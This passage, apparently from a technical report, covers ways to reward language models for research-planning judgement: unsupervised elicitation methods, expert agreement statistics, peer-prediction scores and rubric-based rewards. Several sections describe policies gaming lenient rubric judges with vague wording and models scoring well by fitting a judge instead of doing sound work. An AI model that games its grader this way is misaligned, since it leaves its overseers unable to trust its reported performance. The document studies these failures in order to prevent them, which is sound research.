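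CaT can still reach a better result. The frozen copy takes all four plans as input and may identify D's control as the better one. If it writes this control into the criteria, D gets a reward of 1, the others get 0.8, and the advantages become +1.73 for D and −0.58 for the rest. This depends on the starting model having learned why the control matters. If it has instead learned from published papers that the original model is the usual control, the flaw is a shared error and will enter the criteria for one proposal after another.

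### Consistent answers to opposite questions

Another option is to compare judgements about the plans instead of the plans themselves. A judgement such as "Plan A is a better test than plan D" is either true or false, however long the plans are, so the trainer can require compatible answers to related questions. For example, a judge that prefers A to D should still prefer A when D is listed first. This check catches a judge that always picks the first plan, but not one that always picks the longer plan.

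Contrast-consistent search (CCS) applies a similar test to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each claim, the procedure is:

1. Write the claim as a question, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from one and the average of all the "No" versions from the other, so that the words themselves don't give the answer away.
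3. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to give each version a probability of being true.

The probe has no labels to learn from. It minimises

L = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

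A probe can have a low loss without having found the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency requirement. For any property that a claim either has or lacks, such as being about medicine, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives probabilities of 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. They expect that future methods will also struggle to distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating.

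### Labels that predict one another

Consistency alone allows too many answers, so Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement: a pretrained model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of true/false labels D that maximises

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

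Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two requirements. The sum measures mutual predictability, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

One example uses four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labelling them false, true, false, true is consistent and follows a single idea of harmlessness. Labelling them false, true, true, false is equally consistent, but a model given the first two labels would not predict the last two.

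Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the conflicting pair and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls during the search.

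The last step lets the search escape a poor start. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the initial T of 10, but less than a 1% chance once T has fallen to 1. The separate repair in step 3 matters because the formula penalizes contradictions only lightly. At the usual starting value of α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers U by 2 points, about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86.

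The next table compares the percentage accuracy of ICM, CCS and training on supplied labels, all with Llama models. The CCS figures are slightly inflated because Wen and colleagues used the test labels to choose its best layer and to decide which end of the probe meant "true".

| Judgement | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (answer key) |
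| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (answer key) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label per pair) |

ICM was also 79.7% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. This matters for research judgements because it shows that agreement can sometimes extract knowledge that human labels would miss.

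To train on free text, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. They fitted a reward model to the labelled comparisons and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not from ground truth.

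One result seems to conflict with the finding that random errors do the least damage in majority-vote training. Wen and colleagues made label sets with as many errors as ICM's but in random places, and Llama models did worse with them than with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. The labels were also used as examples in a prompt rather than for training, and a prompt holds a limited number of examples (160 for the chatbot comparisons), which leaves little room for random errors to average out.

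ICM fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model's only instruction was to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM could have as much difficulty finding a research team's own standard for a good experiment.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It treats ICM and related methods as a search for the most coherent behaviour, meaning the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. It proves that such methods succeed when the model's prior is close to the process that generated the data. In the sycophancy example, always preferring the flawed control is as coherent as always preferring the better one. If the model assigns the flawed control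 a higher probability because it is common in papers, the search will favour it.

### Tests under harder conditions

The standard tests may be too easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the datasets in these tests usually have three convenient properties: no feature stands out more than truth, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets without these properties and used Llama 3.1 models to test several methods on them, including CCS and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels.

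To make a feature other than correctness stand out, researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and altered one of the two at random. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with the altered solution. In others, the altered solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was most noticeable. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

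The imbalanced datasets included sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. The methods had to learn from these to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. When almost every training example is safe, safety hardly varies, so a method that looks for a prominent difference may find one other than safety. Anyone trying to label a policy's plans would have the same problem if the policy nearly always chose the same flawed control.

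No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors and adding labelled examples from a much easier task (deciding which of two numbers is larger), but both only partly helped.

The third challenge is the closest to research judgement. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value statements, which have no objective answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political statements middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mention fuzzy conceptual research questions as another case in which a model may not know enough to decide. No method reliably separated the maths from the political statements, so a confident label on "is this the right experiment?" is weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

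## Collecting expert judgements and measuring their reliability

If a trainer can't tell from a model's own plans which control a sycophancy experiment needs, they can ask people who design such experiments. Before using these experts' approval of a plan as a reward, the trainer needs to know how much it depends on the plan and how much on which expert read it.

### What to ask for, and what it costs

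The most direct way to collect expert judgements is to ask for scores. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 79 language-processing researchers review project proposals written by other researchers or by a language model. The reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. A review took 32 minutes on average and cost $25. At those rates, scoring one training step of SRT, which has 16 prompts with 32 rollouts each, would cost $12,800 and take about 270 hours of reviewing.

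Experts use rating scales differently, so one expert's 6 can be another's 8. Pairwise choices ("which of these two plans is better?") avoid this problem but don't show how much better the chosen plan is. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers both rank short proposals in groups of three and score each from 1 to 5, which took about six minutes per proposal.

A written critique is harder to turn into a reward, but other people can check it. In 80 of the 298 reviews that Si and colleagues collected, the reviewer linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new.

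Experts can also predict a result, such as how many points a new training method will lower a sycophancy score. Unlike the other judgements, a prediction can be checked by running the experiment. Experts can overrate some kinds of idea before they see results. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out projects proposed by either a model or humans, and the scores of the model's ideas fell more than those of the human ideas.

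### Blinding and calibration

Experts should not know who wrote a proposal. Si and colleagues removed names and had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts could then tell human ideas from AI ideas only half the time, no better than guessing. In reinforcement learning, every rollout comes from the same model, but a uniform style would still help keep confident wording from earning a reward.

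Experts also shouldn't see one another's ratings at first. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), raters worked blind at first and could revise their ratings after double-checking or discussion. The final ratings agreed closely, but independent agreement can only be measured from the initial ones.

Calibration makes different experts' scores comparable. Si and colleagues defined the points on each scale in words. A statistical correction can remove some of the remaining differences. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the one they used as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, a leading machine learning conference:

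yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is reviewer j's score for paper i, fᵢ is the part common to all the paper's reviewers, bⱼ is the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency explained about 9% of the variation, and personal opinion explained about as much as the common part.

GRPO cancels out an expert's leniency when that expert scores all the rollouts for a prompt. If different experts score different rollouts, a rollout can gain an advantage just because its expert was lenient.

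### Agreement beyond chance

Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the NeurIPS 2014 submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, so they agreed on 74%. But each committee rejected about three quarters of the papers, and two committees deciding at random at the same rates would have agreed on 61%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

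κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For these committees, it is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.33.

Seven years later, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. Many of these disagreements were close calls, and the rate falls to 16.0% if a borderline decision is counted as compatible with the decision category next to it.

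The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Experts would probably also disagree about which research plans are outstanding, so a reward given only to those plans would be noisy.

Agreement on proposals is even lower. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to identify the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The table compares their result with others, using kappas calculated from the published figures.

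| What the experts judged | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 papers: accept or reject | 74.1% | 61.3% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS 2021 papers: accept or reject | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 |
| ICLR 2024 papers on language models: top or bottom quarter | 71.9% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Research ideas: top or bottom quarter | 56.1% | 50% | 0.12 |
| AI safety proposals: which of two is better | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |

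The rows are not strictly comparable because the NeurIPS figures compare whole committees, the next two compare halves of a reviewer group, and the last compares single researchers. Si and colleagues suggest that ideas are harder to judge because reviewers have no experimental results to look at.

More recent studies of finished papers have found similar results. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used nine years of public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to simulate two independent committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on an estimated 20–25% of decisions, with no reliable trend since 2017. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, it somewhat underestimated disagreement. In *FARS* (2026), volunteers reviewed AI-produced papers. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, 28.4% received identical ratings, and the highest and lowest ratings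 were one level apart on average.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether points made in human-written reviews were correct. Two scientists agreed on 84.7% of the points, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies a chance agreement of about 83%. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for much less chance agreement in such cases, was 0.81. A trainer should therefore report the raw agreement and the share of each verdict alongside kappa.

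### From agreement to accuracy

Researchers usually measure agreement between two experts' scores by their correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall in step and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation doesn't change if one expert always scores a fixed amount lower than the other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of ICLR 2026 reviews, based on scores from before authors replied to the reviews.

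Agreement between experts can also indicate how accurate they are. Suppose each score is the sum of the plan's true quality and an error, and that the errors are independent of quality and of each other. If both experts are equally reliable, the correlation between them is

r = V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the errors. The correlation between one expert's score and true quality is then √r. If two experts correlate at 0.36, each correlates with quality at 0.6. This is a maximum, because any error they share raises r without making them more accurate.

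The average of k experts has a reliability of

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With four experts and r = 0.36, the reliability of their average is 1.44 / 2.08, or about 0.69. The average therefore correlates with quality at √0.69, or about 0.83. If r were 0.18, as Baumann and colleagues measured, the correlation with quality would be at most 0.42 for a single reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four.

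The same formula limits how well any judge can match an expert. With r = 0.36, even a perfect judge of quality would correlate at only 0.6 with a single expert's scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about grant review, where a model that matches reviewers weakly isn't necessarily a poor judge.

### Why shared errors break the calculation

Now suppose half of the agreement comes from a shared error, such as a common preference for familiar methods. Two experts' judgements still correlate at 0.36, so the trainer sees no difference, but adding experts helps much less.

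| Experts averaged | Correlation with quality if errors are independent | If half of the agreement is shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The NeurIPS data show how agreement within one panel can mislead. After removing differences in reviewers' leniency, Cortes and Lawrence's model gives a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers of the same paper. They compare this directly with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averages should agree better than single scores, and the formula predicts about 0.75 for committees of three. Reviewers on the same committee therefore seem to have shared some opinions that the other committee did not.

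Discussion is a likely cause. Huang cites a finding that ICLR reviewers disagree with each other about 9–10% less after authors reply. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, however, the correlation between independent committees' scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 for initial scores to 0.586 for final scores.

Comparing two groups of judges can expose an error shared by the members of only one group. In a sample of 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between two AI reviewers and 0.14 between human reviewers. If both groups were measuring the same quality with independent errors, an AI reviewer and a human would correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26, but the actual correlation was 0.15. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the AI reviewers partly agreed on something the humans didn't value.

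Giving judges the same instructions may make their findings more correlated. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers with different designs used the same prompt, and the errors they detected correlated at 0.48, near the top of the 0.2–0.54 range for all pairs. Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with more consistent AI ones may reduce variance but increase bias.

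Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about people. Two committees that both accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but judge badly. Among the papers accepted in 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Citations are an imperfect measure, and looking only at accepted papers narrows the range of scores, but the result is another reason not to treat reliability as accuracy.

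### Discussion and confidence

Reviewers can correct some mistakes by talking to each other. In TASTE, ten AI safety researchers rated 135 proposals, with four researchers rating each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule adds up to about 90 hours of researchers' time. Baig and colleagues compared each reviewer's preferences only with those of the other pair, so that partners persuading each other would not count as agreement.

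Agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after it, but rose from 59% to 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Averaging the scores that confident researchers and their partners had given before talking produced only 57% agreement, but this figure comes from just 44 comparisons and is too uncertain to contradict the formula for averages.

Requiring the proposals to differ by at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 of the 58 pairs. Filters like this make the labels more reliable partly by removing the hard cases, so a model trained on the remaining pairs gets no guidance on close calls.

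Whether filtering helps training depends on how much data it removes. If each preference is right with probability p and errors are independent, two researchers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then means about 62% of preferences are right, and agreement of 68% means 80% are. The total signal from n preferences, relative to their noise, grows roughly with n(2p − 1)². Baig and colleagues had 328 preferences before filtering and 58 after, so this quantity was about 20 and then 21.

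By this rough estimate, filtering neither helps nor hurts training, although 53% is too close to chance for the estimate to be precise. Reliable labels matter more in a benchmark such as TASTE, where a wrong label penalises a model that was right. Filtering also left a set in which one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 preferences, so a model trained on it would mostly learn that person's taste.

### Weighting experts by their errors

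An average or a majority vote treats all experts alike. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. Applied to the question of whether research plans have a flawed control, it works as follows:

1. Start with the majority verdict on each plan.
2. Estimate how often each expert departs from these verdicts, separately for sound and flawed plans.
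3. Recalculate the probability that each plan is flawed, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose the model estimates that two experts are right 60% of the time and a third is right 90% of the time. The first two call a plan sound and the third calls it flawed. If half of all plans are flawed, the odds that this one is flawed are

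(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

That is a probability of 80%, so the expert in the minority prevails.

The method needs each expert to judge many plans that other experts also judge. It also assumes that, among plans with the same correct verdict, experts make errors independently. If three of five experts always approve sycophancy experiments that measure only whether a model yields to pressure, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It then rates the two experts who ask for the missing measurement as less reliable and gives their judgements less weight.

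### Rewarding answers without an answer key

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating and training language models. A separate model, which the paper calls an expert, estimates the probability of answer A_t with and without seeing answer A_s. The score for A_s is

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

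added up over the other answers and the experts. If seeing A_s raises the probability of A_t from 0.2 to 0.4, it earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, it loses the same amount.

Accurate answers help predict one another, but so do answers that share a common mistake. For example, if most experts would accept the original model as the control, an answer that accepts it can earn a good score. The paper guarantees only that honest policies are locally optimal, so a very different policy could score just as well.

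Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how many respondents will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer k earns

log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

where xₖ is the actual share choosing k, ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for k, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second penalises inaccurate predictions and is highest, at zero, when the prediction is exactly right.

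The score encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. From their point of view, their real opinion is therefore most likely to turn out more common than the average prediction.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this score as a reward for a language model, in groups of 64 responses. According to its appendix, honesty is the best strategy in an infinite population and in finite ones that are large enough. The size needed depends on the respondents' prior beliefs, which the trainer doesn't know, but a panel of four experts is probably too small.

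### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues later used the same two questions to choose between answers. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted, even if another answer got more votes.

Suppose 60% of experts say that the original model is an adequate control (answer A), and 40% say that it isn't (answer B). On average, they predicted that 75% would choose A and 25% would choose B. B is 15 points more popular than predicted, so the rule chooses B. The first part of the truth serum score is also higher for B, at log(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47, than for A, at log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22.

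To see why this can work, suppose everyone knows that 90% of experts would choose A if A were right and 60% would choose it if B were right. Nobody knows which is right, so the experts' predictions of A's share fall between 60% and 90%. If B is right, 60% choose A. Those experts might predict 80% on average, and those who choose B 67.5%, for an overall average of 75%, which is higher than A's actual share.

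The rule therefore assumes that the question has a right answer, that respondents understand how opinion depends on it, and that they report their predictions honestly. It can fail if respondents are bad at predicting one another's answers. If they all underestimate how popular a mistake is, the rule will choose the mistake. The rule also needs an informed minority. If every expert shares a misconception and expects the others to share it, the votes will match the predictions and the rule can't identify the right answer.

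Small panels are another problem. With four experts, the share choosing A can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A panel needs at least 43 independent respondents for a 15-point gap to be twice the standard error of the vote. A trainer can easily draw that many samples from a language model, but the samples' errors are not independent because they come from the same weights.

### When to keep the disagreement

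All these methods are meant to find one answer, but some disagreements don't have one. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the TASTE discussions by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More reading or discussion can fix mistakes like these. In 23%, however, the researchers differed in what they expected, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

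In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. Each explained their reasons, but neither changed their ranking much. Averaging their scores would hide the choice between favouring a simple first step and favouring novelty. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* likewise describes differences between grant reviewers as often systematic, because reviewers emphasise different aspects of a proposal.

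When experts still disagree after correcting misreadings and sharing what they know, the trainer should usually store every score with the reasons for it. A judge model can then learn to predict the share of experts who would approve. The trainer can score these predictions by squared error. If 60% of experts approve, predicting 0.6 gives an average squared error of 0.24 per expert, while predicting 1 gives 0.40, so the model minimizes its error by predicting the actual share.

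GRPO still needs a single number for each rollout. The trainer can leave out comparisons where experts disagree over values, or ask experts to score each criterion separately and choose the weights openly, as in a rubric. When experts disagree about how well a technique will generalise, it is better to record each expert's prediction and run the experiment when it becomes affordable.

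## Turning expert criteria into a reward with rubrics

At $25 a review, it is too expensive for experts to score every rollout in a training run, but they can write down their criteria for a judge model to apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational assessment and requires each criterion to be one that a judge can verify independently of the others.

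### From criteria to a number

For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Write a list of criteria and give each one a weight.
2. Sample a group of rollouts from the policy, which doesn't see the criteria.
3. Have a judge model decide which criteria each rollout meets.
4. Combine the marks into one reward per rollout, then compute the advantages and update the policy as usual.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks with a weighted sum:

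r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the rollout meets it and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Common mistakes, called pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9, and a rollout earns it by avoiding the mistake. If the rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

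One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. An essential criterion is that the answer gives a dose of about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An important criterion is that it explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first.

Alternatively, the judge can read the criteria and their labels, then give the whole rollout a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but a low rating doesn't show which criterion the rollout failed.

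Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall judgement worked best. Training on it produced scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than training on 1–10 ratings given without a rubric. It was only slightly better than training with a judge that had no rubric but could compare each rollout with a reference answer.

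GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA is more trustworthy because GPQA has an answer key.

### Scoring a sycophancy plan

Suppose the policy must again plan a test of a method that fine-tunes a model on quiz questions containing users' wrong suggestions. An expert writes five criteria and gives them the weights above. The table shows the marks a lenient judge might give to three plans that differ only in their control.

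| Criterion | Weight | No suitable control | Control mentioned | Control designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures whether the model abandons a right answer when the user merely objects | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measures whether the model corrects a wrong answer when given evidence | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controls for the extra practice on quiz questions | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Justifies the sample size | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
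| Avoids testing on questions from the training set | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The second plan says only that "appropriate controls will account for additional training". The third describes a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on the same questions without the suggestions. Both meet the third criterion as the expert worded it, so the vague sentence in the second plan earns as much credit as the working design in the third.

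Suppose that in a group of eight plans, five have no suitable control, two only mention a control, and one actually designs it. If the judge accepts all three plans that include a control, each gets an advantage of +1.29. Training then reinforces two vague mentions for every real design, and a vague mention is easier to learn than a design. If the judge accepted only the real design, that plan's advantage would be +2.65 and the other seven would each get −0.38.

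The expert can close this gap by asking for details that a vague plan lacks: which model is the control, what data it trains on, and which comparison isolates the effect of the suggestions. But someone must first anticipate the shortcut or notice it in the rollouts.

### Criteria drawn from research papers

Few experts would write separate criteria for thousands of research problems, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took criteria from published papers. For each of 6,872 machine learning papers, a language model extracted a research goal, 15 draft criteria and a reference solution. A second model reduced the criteria to ten.

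The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, received only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the criteria and the reference solution. Grading is easier than planning because the grader can check the plan against what the paper's authors found necessary.

For each criterion, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. It counted the criterion as met only if that part broke none of them. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan was too long or lacked the required markers.

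Goel and colleagues had 25 machine learning experts compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons (described in the abstract as 70% of goals). The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

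All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original model's plan on two. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, the expected numbers would be about 34 and 3. The experts therefore clearly preferred the trained model's plans overall, but showed little sign of agreeing on which goals the training helped with.

The gains were also uneven. The trained model won 72.5% of comparisons on soundness but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. A possible cause appears in the training records, where the frozen grader's scores for cost and effort kept improving while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, got worse. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also diverged as the plans filled with unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100.

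Nobody carried out the plans, so the study shows only that experts preferred them. Their preference is stronger evidence than a judge model's score, but both measure approval rather than whether the plans work.

### Rewarding the replication of papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade finished experiments instead of plans. Its task collection, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers. An agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it, usually with a smaller-scale experiment.

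Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's claim more than the look of the plot. The rubric covers visual match, support for the claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the compute budget, and scientific integrity. The judge is Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to inspect the original figure, the code and the full record of the evaluated agent's work, and it can rerun the code. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average.

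A vague sentence is less likely to pass this judge, since the judge can check whether the code contains the control. Its verdicts are still noisy, so Falck and colleagues averaged three per rollout. They also had the judge divide credit among the agent's turns so that GRPO would give more weight to the steps that mattered.

They used this reward to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs Codex as a tool. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of its training tasks, which were in machine learning, and on 60% of the held-out tasks, which applied AI to science. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's.

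The judge that supplied the training reward also scored this evaluation. Of the three models, only Faraday had been trained on the judge's scores, so the comparison can't separate better science from a better fit to the judge. Falck and colleagues partly addressed this by rewriting Codex's prompt 24 times using the judge's feedback, and Codex's score barely improved. But rewriting a prompt is a much weaker way to fit a model to a judge than training its weights.

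The human checks leave the question open. On tasks chosen because the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler judge, Falck and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.66 between two runs of the rubric judge, 0.30 between two humans, and only 0.19 between the judge and humans. The judge is consistent, but its rankings often differ from human ones, and averaging three verdicts can't correct differences that recur across runs.

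In a second check, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. Falck and colleagues had picked those cases because the judge strongly favoured Faraday, and they say the result can't show what humans would prefer on average.

They did find signs of better practice when they read the records by hand. In one task, the figure showed that small networks could learn precise timing. When training failed, the coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. This example, too, comes from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest.

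### A hundred expert judgements and a denser reward

A third approach needs little work from experts. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), the task is to rewrite a question so that a search engine finds the right documents. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. The researchers turn these explanations into one rubric with four criteria and check that a judge model using it ranks rewrites as the experts did before they start training.

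The judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The expert part of the reward is

R_expert = Σ w·s/2

where s is the mark and the weights w add up to 1. The full reward mixes this with an automatic score for the documents found:

R = a·R_search + (1 − a)·R_expert

Graded marks matter because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the probability of such a group is

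pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, this is 0.43. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 44% of groups had some variation under the mixed reward, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The trained model found relevant documents among the top three results up to 6% more often.

The experiment provides little evidence of how much the experts contributed, because it used general-knowledge questions with known answers and its search score counts a document as relevant if it contains the known answer. Graded marks also carry the risk that, when eight research plans are equally good and the judge's marks differ only by chance, GRPO still turns those differences into full-sized advantages.

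### Who should write the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources by training the same model with different rewards on 3,500 HealthBench prompts. They then tested each version on 1,000 other prompts, using physicians' rubrics.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
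| Criteria from a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria from physicians | 34.8 |
| Criteria from a model with the reference answer | 35.9 |

The one-point difference between the last two rows is too small to rank them. The reference answer made a larger difference, which suggests that a model can phrase criteria about as well as a physician if it has expert material to draw on. Without that material, the choice of model mattered less, as rubrics from six models produced scores between 31.1% and 34.2%.

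In research, a paper can serve as the reference answer, as it did for Goel and colleagues. But a paper records the approach its authors took, and a criterion drawn from it may penalise a better approach. Such criteria can also pass on a field's shared habits, such as a flawed choice of control, just as rubrics that a model writes for itself can pass on the model's habits.

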